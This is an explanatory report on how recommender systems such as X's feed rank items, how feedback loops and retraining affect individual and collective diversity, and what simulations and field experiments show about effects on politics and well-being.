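# Recommender Systems Designed for Feedback Effects and Collective Outcomes

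## What is a recommender system, and what would make one complexity-aware?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. The items can be posts on a social network, songs, products, news articles or driving routes. Online shops and streaming services offer far more items than any customer could look through, so the order in which they appear strongly influences what people read, hear and buy. A creator here means anyone who supplies items, including sellers and politicians as well as musicians and journalists.

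Ordinary recommenders estimate what each individual user will respond to and put it at the top. But millions of people may use the same system, and it learns from what they do, so their separate choices can together produce a result nobody chose. A collective outcome is a population-wide result of this kind, such as demand concentrating on a few products, political polarization, or a traffic jam.

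### How a feed is built

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has released code for its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) covered the January 2026 release, and X (2026) published a larger one in May that describes each stage.

The first stage, retrieval, cuts the whole stock of posts down to a number small enough to examine closely. X takes recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. (Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.) To find the strangers' posts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, p_u, and another turns each post into a list of the same length, q_i. The score of item i for user u is the dot product of the two:

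s(u,i) = p_u · q_i

To get the score, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose each list has only two entries, the first tracking an interest in football and the second an interest in cooking. A user with p_u = (0.9, 0.2) and a match report with q_i = (0.8, 0.1) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A recipe with q_i = (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the match report is the more likely recommendation. Real lists are much longer (the small demonstration model in X's release uses 256 entries), and their entries rarely have such clear meanings. Training sets the entries by adjusting them until the items people engaged with tend to score above the items they did not.

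X then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. A ranking model takes what remains and estimates the probability that this user will perform each of fifteen actions on each post, from liking and replying to muting the author. The final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score(u,i) = Σ_a w_a × P(a | u,i)

Here w_a is the weight X gives to action a. The weight is positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. X sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

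The weights matter a great deal. In the set Twitter published in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to a post reproduced in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. To see the effect of the weights, we can score two posts with invented probabilities, then lower only the reply weight from 27 to 2.

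| Post | P(like) | P(retweet) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 27 | Score, reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.390 | 0.140 |
| Political jibe | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.855 | 0.105 |

The jibe scores well above the photograph under the first rule and below it under the second, although the posts and the user are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 3.75, where the jibe's two extra replies per hundred views exactly offset the photograph's fifteen extra likes.

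Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that this design is standard on most major platforms, and that Twitter kept the formula outside its code because it needed to change the weights so often. He was also glad that Twitter apparently didn't predict dwelling, meaning pausing on a post while scrolling, because a feed that rewards pauses will promote trashy material that people stare at but would never share. The fifteen actions on X's 2026 list include dwelling.

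X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps the scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. A separate step then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that no single account fills the screen.

### The feedback loop

Narayanan says that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If so, the source of the data matters, and a recommender already in use produces some of its own data.

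Suppose a music service shows a listener ten songs and she plays two. The service records the plays and retrains its model, and next week's ten songs are more like those two, so she is likely to play more of the same sort. The record contains almost nothing about songs she was never shown, so the model has little basis for predicting whether she would like them. In this feedback loop, recommendations shape choices, and those choices become the next training data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) represents the loop with a score that changes over time. R(u,i,t) is the estimated relevance of item i to user u at time t, and it changes each time the system retrains on choices that users made partly from its list and partly on their own. In the paper's simulations, each person's consumption became less varied as the cycle repeated.

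The feedback loop makes a user's record hard to interpret. If a listener plays more jazz in June than in January, the service may have found a taste she already had, or it may have created one. The second case is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the recommendations caused. A myopic recommender, one that maximises the immediate response and ignores later effects, treats both cases the same because she pressed play in both. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) warns that a system trained only on short-term engagement can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. The data it collects keep reinforcing what it already does. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that the loop magnifies small early differences, so an item can end up far ahead of others only because it started slightly ahead.

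### Where to look for the effects

Researchers have studied these effects in separate fields and with different vocabularies. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) covers 144 articles on social media, online retail (where it includes music and film streaming), urban navigation and transport, and generative AI. It groups the findings by the level at which each study measured its outcome.

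Individual outcomes are effects on users. One experiment in the survey followed Spotify listeners for six weeks and found that a well-chosen starting playlist made them explore more varied music, though the effect faded. Item outcomes are effects on the things recommended. On Amazon and Barnes & Noble, books with stronger recommendations sold more copies and at higher prices. Systemic outcomes are effects on the whole population. In traffic simulations of Milan, navigation advice cut total carbon emissions when about half the drivers followed it and raised them when very many or very few did, so no single driver's trip would show whether the advice helped the city.

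Model outcomes are effects in the opposite direction, from users to the recommender. An audit of TikTok with automated accounts gives an idea of these effects. Following an account, liking a video and watching more of it did the most to change what the feed offered next. However, Pappalardo and colleagues classify that audit under items, and the only model outcome they record is the decay of generative AI models that train on their own output. They consider this a gap in the research, which has studied how recommenders affect people much more than how people's choices affect recommenders.

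The same change can look good at one level and bad at another. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and collective diversity is how evenly the whole population's consumption is spread over the available items. Suppose ten shoppers each buy one book, all different, from a shop that stocks ten titles. The shop then recommends the first title to everybody, and the nine who lack it buy it. Those nine now own two titles each instead of one, so individual diversity has risen. But the first title now accounts for ten of the nineteen copies sold. The Gini coefficient, a measure of unevenness that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (everything goes to one item), has risen from 0 to about 0.43, so collective diversity has fallen. Pappalardo and colleagues report that many retail studies find this combination.

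Systemic outcomes are also the hardest to test on real people. An online shop can show recommendations to a random half of its customers and compare the halves, since the two groups barely affect each other. But drivers with a navigation app share the road with drivers who lack one, so if the app clears a motorway, both groups arrive sooner. This is called interference. One person's treatment affects other people's outcomes, so comparing the groups no longer isolates the treatment's effect. Interference is a large part of why navigation research relies on simulation, and the survey found few controlled experiments outside retail.

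### The case that common goods drop out

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest argument that ordinary design goes wrong at the collective level. Seventeen researchers wrote it, from artificial intelligence and from complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts. The 2023 version is a preprint, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025).

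Pedreschi and colleagues argue that research on recommenders mostly aims to maximise the utility of the individual user and the profit of the company, and so gives little consideration to goods that people hold in common. They connect this with methodological individualism, the doctrine that explains what happens in a society as the sum of its members' actions. A designer who thinks this way checks that each recommendation suits the person who receives it and assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the combined effect will also be good. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Pedreschi and colleagues compare the danger to the enclosures, which turned collectively used land into private property. They also object to how few companies own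 the large recommenders, but their argument about common goods applies whoever the owner is.

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders differ from librarians, friends and television advertisements, which influenced choices long before computers did, because AI has magnified five aspects of that influence at once. Recommenders are pervasive, appearing on every kind of online platform. They are persuasive because they draw on detailed records of individual choices. They leave a trace because the platform stores both the suggestion and what the person did next. They are fast because a company can retrain them with little human oversight. They are also complex, in that they connect enormous numbers of users with enormous numbers of products.

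The claim about persuasion is the weakest of these. Accurate predictions alone do not show that a system influences people, since it may just be offering them what they would have found anyway. The claims about traceability and speed are stronger. A recommender records each response and can alter its next suggestion to the same person, whereas a librarian may never hear whether a reader finished the book, and a television advertisement reaches every viewer in the same form. Broadcasters did study their audiences and change their schedules, so this is a difference of degree, though a large one.

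Sources also disagree somewhat on whether platforms pursue engagement as single-mindedly as this account implies. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published the view that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. According to 2021 testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, established platforms use many signals and typically do not aim simply at maximising short-run engagement. X's negative weights on blocks and reports fit that description. But all fifteen probabilities in X's formula concern the same viewer. If that viewer enjoys a post that makes life worse for somebody else, the harm does not lower the post's score. Adding more signals of this type can make a feed better for its user without accounting for anyone else, so the objection weakens the criticism about engagement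 but leaves the one about common goods mostly intact.

### Three departures from ordinary design

A complexity-aware recommender is one whose designers kept in view the feedback loop, the interactions among users and the responses of other parties. The phrase describes a way of designing and does not name any one algorithm. A single expression shows what it adds. Let v_u(t) be the benefit to user u in period t, and C(t) a measure of some collective outcome, such as how evenly listeners spread their attention over musicians. The designer picks the ranking rule that maximises

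Σ_t δ^t [ Σ_u v_u(t) + λ C(t) ]

where δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts and λ sets how much the collective outcome counts. An ordinary engagement ranker is the special case in which only the present period matters, λ is zero, and predicted engagement stands in for benefit.

To account for later effects, a recommender system's objective has to sum results over more than one period. An objective that counts results over weeks or months is called a long-horizon objective. For example, a music service might train its system on whether listeners are still subscribed in three months rather than on whether they skip the next song.

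Counting effects on others means setting λ above zero. The service might then accept a slightly worse match for one listener to keep recommending less famous musicians. How much worse the match may become is a value judgment that data can't settle.

To allow for adaptation, a recommender has to account for how people respond to its ranking rule. If the service starts to reward songs that nobody skips in the first half minute, musicians may start writing songs to hold listeners for that long. A rule that worked well on last year's catalogue may then work badly on the songs written in response to it. In the expression above, both v_u(t) and C(t) therefore depend on what creators and users do once they have learned how the ranking works.

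A design can make one of these departures without the others, and most do. X's penalty for repeated authors, for example, looks at the list as a whole but still serves only the person reading it. The departures also change what counts as a fair test. The usual test replays a log of past behaviour and checks whether the model predicts the clicks, with the catalogue and everyone else's behaviour held still. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, observe that such a test cannot reveal whether a system narrows political or cultural diversity over a period of years. (Kertész is also one of the seventeen behind *Human-AI coevolution*, so this is not an independent verdict, but the point is sound on its own terms.)

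Little of the relevant work uses the word "complexity". Some of it, under the name "diversity", covers ways to vary a list or spread attention over more items. Researchers working on "long-term value" train systems on delayed results. "Bridging" systems rank items by approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and researchers working on "fairness over time" study whether creators keep a reasonable share of attention as the system is repeatedly retrained. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues address the same issues from an ethical perspective and use the term "values".

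## How do feedback loops change what people choose, alone and together?

A feedback loop can turn a slight preference into a nearly uniform feed even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose a news app offers two topics, A and B, and a user clicks 55% of the posts she sees about A and 45% of those about B. The app starts with an even split, and each time it retrains, it sets each topic's share of the feed to that topic's share of the last round's clicks.

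In the first round, 100 posts bring 27.5 clicks on A and 22.5 on B, so A gets 55% of the second round. Now A has more posts as well as a higher click rate, and its share of the clicks rises again. If a is A's share of the feed in one round and a′ its share in the next, then

a′/(1 − a′) = (55/45) × a/(1 − a)

The odds for A grow by a factor of 55/45 every round. After ten rounds they are about 7.4 times as large, and A fills 88% of the feed. The app's error is to count clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic, so it treats the effects of its own earlier recommendations as her taste.

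A simple safeguard is to split 20% of the slots evenly between the two topics, regardless of clicks. A's share of the slots is then 0.1 plus 0.8 times its share of the clicks, and it settles at the square root of 0.45, or about 67%.

| Retraining rounds | A's share of the feed | Clicks per 100 posts | A's share with 20% of slots split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50.5 | 54% |
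| 5 | 73% | 52.3 | 63% |
| 10 | 88% | 53.8 | 66% |
| 20 | 98% | 54.8 | 67% |

A company that tracked only clicks would see a small, steady improvement while topic B nearly disappeared. In the long run, the safeguard reduces clicks by about three per hundred posts.

The effect on the whole population depends on whose clicks train the feed. Say 60% of users prefer A at these rates and 40% prefer B by the same margin. If the app trains a separate feed for each user, every feed narrows to one topic, but the platform as a whole still shows both, in a ratio of about 60 to 40. If it trains one feed on everybody's clicks, the average click rates are 51% for A and 49% for B. The drift is slower, but after fifty rounds A fills 88% of the feed for everyone, including the people who prefer B. Most real recommenders fall between these cases, because they predict one person's clicks partly from the clicks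 of similar people.

### The early theory

Two papers from the late 2010s supplied much of the theory. They are now dated because later simulations use real purchase records and newer algorithms, but the later work still builds on them.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a single user whose interest in each item, μ_t, changes slightly every time the recommender shows the item and the user clicks or ignores it. They call the process degenerate if interest can move arbitrarily far from where it began, towards obsession or disgust. They proved that this happens under mild conditions if the system shows an item forever. The conditions are that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above some threshold, and some chance of falling further when it is below it.

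That criterion is weak, because it includes a person whose interest keeps swinging back. To show that interest runs away and doesn't return, the theorem also needs steps of limited size and an average push outward at both extremes. In the simplest version of the model, μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b, interest runs away when k is positive, meaning that exposure reinforces it. Interest settles down when k is between −2 and 0, meaning that it is pulled back to a resting level, as might happen when someone tires of a song. We can't tell from the mathematics which case describes real people.

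When seeing an item increases a user's interest in it, the recommender controls only how fast the user's interests degenerate. In a simulation with 100 items, five of them shown at a time, a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly narrowed quickly to a few items. Algorithms that deliberately try items whose appeal is uncertain narrowed more slowly, and random recommendation was slowest. Adding a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up degeneration, because it then showed items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it had first favoured. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration. The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time. A growing catalogue lets the system cap how often it shows any item, whereas a fixed one forces it to keep showing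 some item indefinitely.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tested whether users' choices become more alike when their tastes stay fixed. They simulated 100 users, each of whom chose one item per round, and compared ordinary recommenders with an ideal one based on how much each user would actually enjoy each item. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed.

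Comparing overlap with the ideal level matters because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices. When a recommender trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When it retrained every round, overlap rose above the ideal and kept climbing under every algorithm except random choice, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who benefited least were generally those whose behaviour had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. An average can therefore hide that most of the harm falls on people with unusual tastes.

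### The diversity paradox

Neither paper settles how individual and collective diversity change together. When individual diversity rises and collective diversity falls, as in the bookshop example, researchers call it the diversity paradox. They usually trace it to Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar's 2009 paper on recommenders and sales, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. A field experiment with real customers, published by Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar in 2019, provides some evidence for it. They found that introducing a recommender reduced collective diversity, while individual diversity stayed the same or rose slightly.

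Barlacchi and colleagues re-examined the paradox in February 2026 with a simulation built on real records. They used purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 American Amazon customers between 2018 and 2020, and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists between 2006 and 2008. On each simulated day, a person consumes as many items as the real person did, but the items they choose can differ.

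For each choice, the simulated person follows the recommender with probability η, called the adoption rate. If she follows it, she picks from its list of 20 items, favouring those with higher scores. Otherwise she picks from a different list, made up of 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items she already consumes often, and 20% random items she has never tried. The recommender retrains at the end of each month, and the simulation runs for 24 months, or epochs. Barlacchi and colleagues ran the simulation at adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, with eight recommenders that ranged from simple co-purchase counts to neural networks, and repeated every combination five times.

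On Amazon, collective diversity generally fell as adoption rose. The largest change came with SpectralCF, an algorithm that finds broad patterns in the network linking customers to items. With it, the collective Gini coefficient ended at 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. In one sample of items, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. Three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between customers. On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little and overlap rose by at most 15%, partly because listeners had far more artists to choose from and less in common to start with.

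Another possible reason is that some of the concentration on Amazon came from the first ranking, not from retraining. In accuracy tests run before the simulation, SpectralCF's recommendations on Amazon covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, about 25 items. DCN-V2 and BPR, the other two algorithms that concentrated demand most, covered 4% and 7%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57%. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it didn't include a recommender that trained once and then stayed fixed.

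### Why individual diversity seems to rise and fall at once

The individual results look contradictory. At the end of the simulation, people with higher adoption rates generally had a lower individual Gini, meaning their consumption was more even. The difference was slight on Amazon and large on Last.fm. Yet Barlacchi and colleagues also found that, at any given adoption rate, the individual Gini rose steadily over the 24 months, so consumption became less even.

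A hypothetical example shows how a recommender can appear to make individual consumption more varied even as variety falls over time. Suppose the average Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when nobody follows recommendations, and from 0.30 to 0.50 when everybody does. Comparing the final values suggests that the recommender increases variety, but variety shrinks over time in both groups. In the simulation, the adoption rate mostly changed the starting level, not the direction of change. Barlacchi and colleagues infer that the paradox comes largely from comparing final values, and that the feedback loop reduces individual diversity over time.

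The first inference is sound. The second is doubtful, because individual diversity also declines at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody takes a recommendation. The decline probably comes from the rule for independent choices, which draws heavily on what a person already consumes and on what is already popular, so each purchase makes the same purchase more likely next time. The recommender seems to add little to this effect, since the individual Gini climbs in much the same way at every adoption rate. The evidence that the recommender contributes is stronger for collective concentration on Amazon, which rose faster in the early months when adoption was higher.

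The individual Gini can also mislead, because here it includes only the items a person has already consumed. A listener who has played two artists fifty times each has a Gini of 0. If she then tries eight new artists once each, it rises to 0.73, so exploring makes her appear much less diverse. The coefficient measures how evenly people divide their attention among things they already use. Telling whether their range is growing or shrinking would require a count of distinct items. The apparent benefit of high adoption needs the same caution. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini, but hardly any artist gained new listeners, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that people had only redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. The collective Gini is more reliable in this respect because it counts the whole catalogue.

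### Restaurants, bars and who else is there

In cities, recommendations affect where people go. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) simulated 1,083 New York residents choosing among about 23,000 venues, then repeated the simulation for Tokyo with similar results. Real check-ins from 2012 and 2013 determined the type of place each person visited next, such as a bar or a museum. The specific venue came either from a recommender retrained every week or from a standard model of how people move around, which mixes returns to familiar places with visits to new ones.

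The diversity paradox appeared clearly under MultiVAE, a neural network. Between no adoption and full adoption, the average individual Gini fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the collective Gini rose by 47% to 0.7. To explain this, Mauro and colleagues looked at the venues people visited for the first time. People tended to go to the same new places as everyone else. The most popular tenth of venues had received 33% of the links between people and places in the original data, but it received 57% of the new links under MultiVAE.

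ItemKNN, which recommends venues that share visitors with those a person already goes to, was an exception. It slightly lowered both the individual and collective Gini, so whether a feedback loop concentrates demand can depend on the algorithm. However, the comparison is between adoption rates, so it doesn't show that anyone's habits became more varied over the weeks. It also doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the algorithm's first ranking.

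A follow-up study, *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, October 2026), simulated three years of restaurant trips in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, using GPS records of real daily schedules. It ran each of four algorithms in two versions. One version retrained weekly on the previous four months of visits. The other, the control missing from the earlier work, trained once and never changed.

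In the last six months, between 21% and 71% of restaurants had no simulated visitors when the algorithm retrained, compared with 5% to 30% when it didn't. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss, depending on the city and the algorithm. Retraining has this effect because a restaurant that nobody visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the system never recommends it again. Losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that started with few visits, and somewhat heavier in poorer ones.

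These figures show what the loop can do under strong assumptions. In the main version, every resident follows the recommender on every restaurant trip, so a restaurant that it stops recommending can't regain visitors. If residents sometimes chose for themselves, a few would visit that restaurant and put it back in the data. "No visitors" also refers only to the simulated residents, a sample of 4,000 to 8,000 people in each area, so it doesn't mean that the restaurant would close.

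Weng and colleagues also measured income segregation in restaurants. Their index is 0 when the people around someone come equally from four income groups, and 1 when they all come from one group. The most accurate algorithm, which recommended the places a person already visited most, left people 15% to 21% more segregated than they were in the real data. About three quarters of that increase came from retraining. Two algorithms that relied more on other people's visits reduced income segregation, but they made people's choices of restaurant four to six times as similar as in the real data. The most accurate algorithm would give a city neither income mixing nor a wide range of surviving restaurants, and the other two would give it only income mixing.

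### A real experiment that found the reverse

The largest contrast with the simulations comes from an experiment at Spotify. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network chose the suggestions based on their music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country.

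Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the personalised group had 11.5% lower individual diversity but 6% higher diversity across listeners, the opposite of the diversity paradox. Each person kept to fewer categories, such as comedy or true crime, and those categories varied more from person to person.

The 11.5% fall in individual diversity covers only people who streamed podcasts. Across all users, individual diversity rose by 21%, because people who listen to no podcasts score zero and personalisation led many more people to start. The two groups of listeners behind the 11.5% figure may also differ, since some people in the personalised group would never have listened if they had been shown a list of popular shows. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a fall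 there too. That estimate depends on the strong assumption that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people, but it makes a real narrowing more likely.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the algorithms, settings and measures differ. The measure can't fully explain the collective result, because the Gini coefficient still fell, from 0.692 to 0.642, when Holtz and colleagues counted individual podcasts instead of categories. The comparison group probably matters more. Lee and Hosanagar compared a recommender with no recommender, whereas Spotify compared personal suggestions with a popularity list. A popularity list sends whole groups of people to the same ten shows, so almost any personalised list will spread attention more widely.

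The experiment also didn't test a feedback loop, because Spotify fixed the suggestions before it began and never updated them. The row disappeared as soon as a user played or followed a podcast. The effects faded quickly after the two weeks ended, but Spotify changed how prominently it displayed podcasts in the following months, so the later figures are hard to interpret. The experiment is good evidence of what personalisation does at first, compared with a popularity list, but not of what it does after two years of retraining.

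### What simulations assume

Simulations can cover those two years and then repeat them with a single change. Weng and colleagues could compare the same simulated Boston with and without retraining, whereas interference between diners would spoil that comparison in a real city. Outsiders can also use simulations to study systems that companies don't let them inspect. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for building such models, includes a version of Chaney and colleagues' comparison between training once and training repeatedly, so other researchers can change its assumptions and see how the results change.

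Simulation results depend most on how the simulated people are assumed to choose. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated eight algorithms on film, music and shopping data and found that collective diversity fell under nearly all of them. In each round, their simulated users must pick one of 30 recommended items, all with equal probability, and give it a random rating around four out of five. They can't ignore a poor list, go elsewhere or complain. They rate bad recommendations as highly as good ones on average, and the algorithms train on those ratings in the next round. These assumptions are bound to produce a strong feedback loop, and Holzleitner and colleagues accept that its strength may differ in practice.

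Other simplifications have less predictable effects. Except in the work of Jiang and colleagues, the simulated people don't develop new tastes from what they see. The simulations also leave out direct influence between users, which models of opinion include, and changes in what creators make once they learn what the system rewards. Assigning everyone the same adoption rate ignores the difference between a tourist who relies on a map to choose every meal and a resident who rarely opens it.

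Simulations are more reliable for comparing algorithms than for estimating the size of their effects. When Weng and colleagues varied adoption between 25% and 75% in Boston, and also varied restaurant capacity, their four algorithms kept the same order from most to least segregating. This stable ranking is better evidence than any single percentage from the main run. Mauro and colleagues call their work a "what-if analysis" and offer their results as conjectures for others to test on real platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request the data needed for such tests, but the detailed rules appeared only in July 2025.

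## How much do the feeds now in use affect politics and well-being?

Experiments on real users suggest that an engagement-ranked feed can show people angrier and more partisan posts. Most of these experiments have found no lasting effect on how people feel about the other party, though one on X changed political opinions. Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

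Studies of these effects most often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Researchers commonly ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta and academic researchers ran several experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest of these, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one that puts the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on both platforms, but over three months there was no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

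A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may have offset each other. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts and showed people more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms it increased the amount of untrustworthy content.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber idea more directly. The researchers estimated the political leaning of 23,377 Facebook users and the friends, pages and groups that supplied their feeds. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from sources that shared a user's leaning lower in the treated group's feeds. Those sources then supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. More of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning than from sources with the opposite leaning.

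Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Reducing the number of reshared posts in another experiment didn't change political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Andy Guess, who led the chronological-feed study.

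One possible reason for the null result is that Facebook contains little politics. For the median American user, only 6.9% of posts were about politics or civic issues. If the experiment reduced the like-minded share of political posts by as many percentage points as it did for other posts, it replaced about one like-minded political post for every hundred posts people saw. Strict echo chambers were also less common than critics feared, since about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

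Meta's involvement is a reasonable concern, but the academics had the final say on the analysis, took no money from the company and could publish whatever they found.

### What an engagement ranking selects

Twitter, before it became X, had much more political content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, recruited 806 of its users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

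The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 SD more hostility toward political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also reported feeling 0.17 SD worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. They reported these reactions moments after reading a single tweet, and the reactions may not last.

Milli and colleagues also asked people, for each tweet they were shown, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so on politics at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

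Ranking posts by what users say they want has the drawback that it can hide posts from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might find more civil ones from the other side.

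In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in people's broader values. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, and checked which of those posts X moved into the "For You" feed.

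They compared the lists with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking favoured. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A repeat of the study also found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

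Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies were much less consistent with those values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X has given predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore lead the system to show her more of them, which would be a feedback loop like those in the simulations.

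The evidence for that explanation is weak. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded engagement, and the labelled data contain 961 actions by 149 people, which would mean only about 65 replies. The study is also observational, so nobody changed the weight on replies to test the effect. Its main measure was a mismatch of values, and a post can express values that a reader ranks low without making her angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as a finding about rage.

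Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the idea in a response that 404 Media added to its article. Bier wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that X had recently boosted it fifteenfold on friends' posts. He said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X's feed has changed somewhat since Epstein and colleagues measured it in 2024.

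### Do people change their minds?

Showing people more partisan material doesn't necessarily persuade them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans, using a copy of YouTube's interface that the researchers built. In the first three, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, drawn from YouTube's real recommendations. In a slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched. In a balanced version, two did.

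The slanted version changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced version, it raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But opinions on the two issues hardly moved. The only significant shifts were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. The tests could detect persuasion, because moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

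The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and found no difference in opinions afterwards. They had to build the escalating sequences themselves, because the YouTube recommendations they collected didn't escalate.

The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but too short to measure the effects of years of viewing. The recommendations also weren't based on participants' viewing history, so the experiments tested slanted lists rather than a system that learns from each person.

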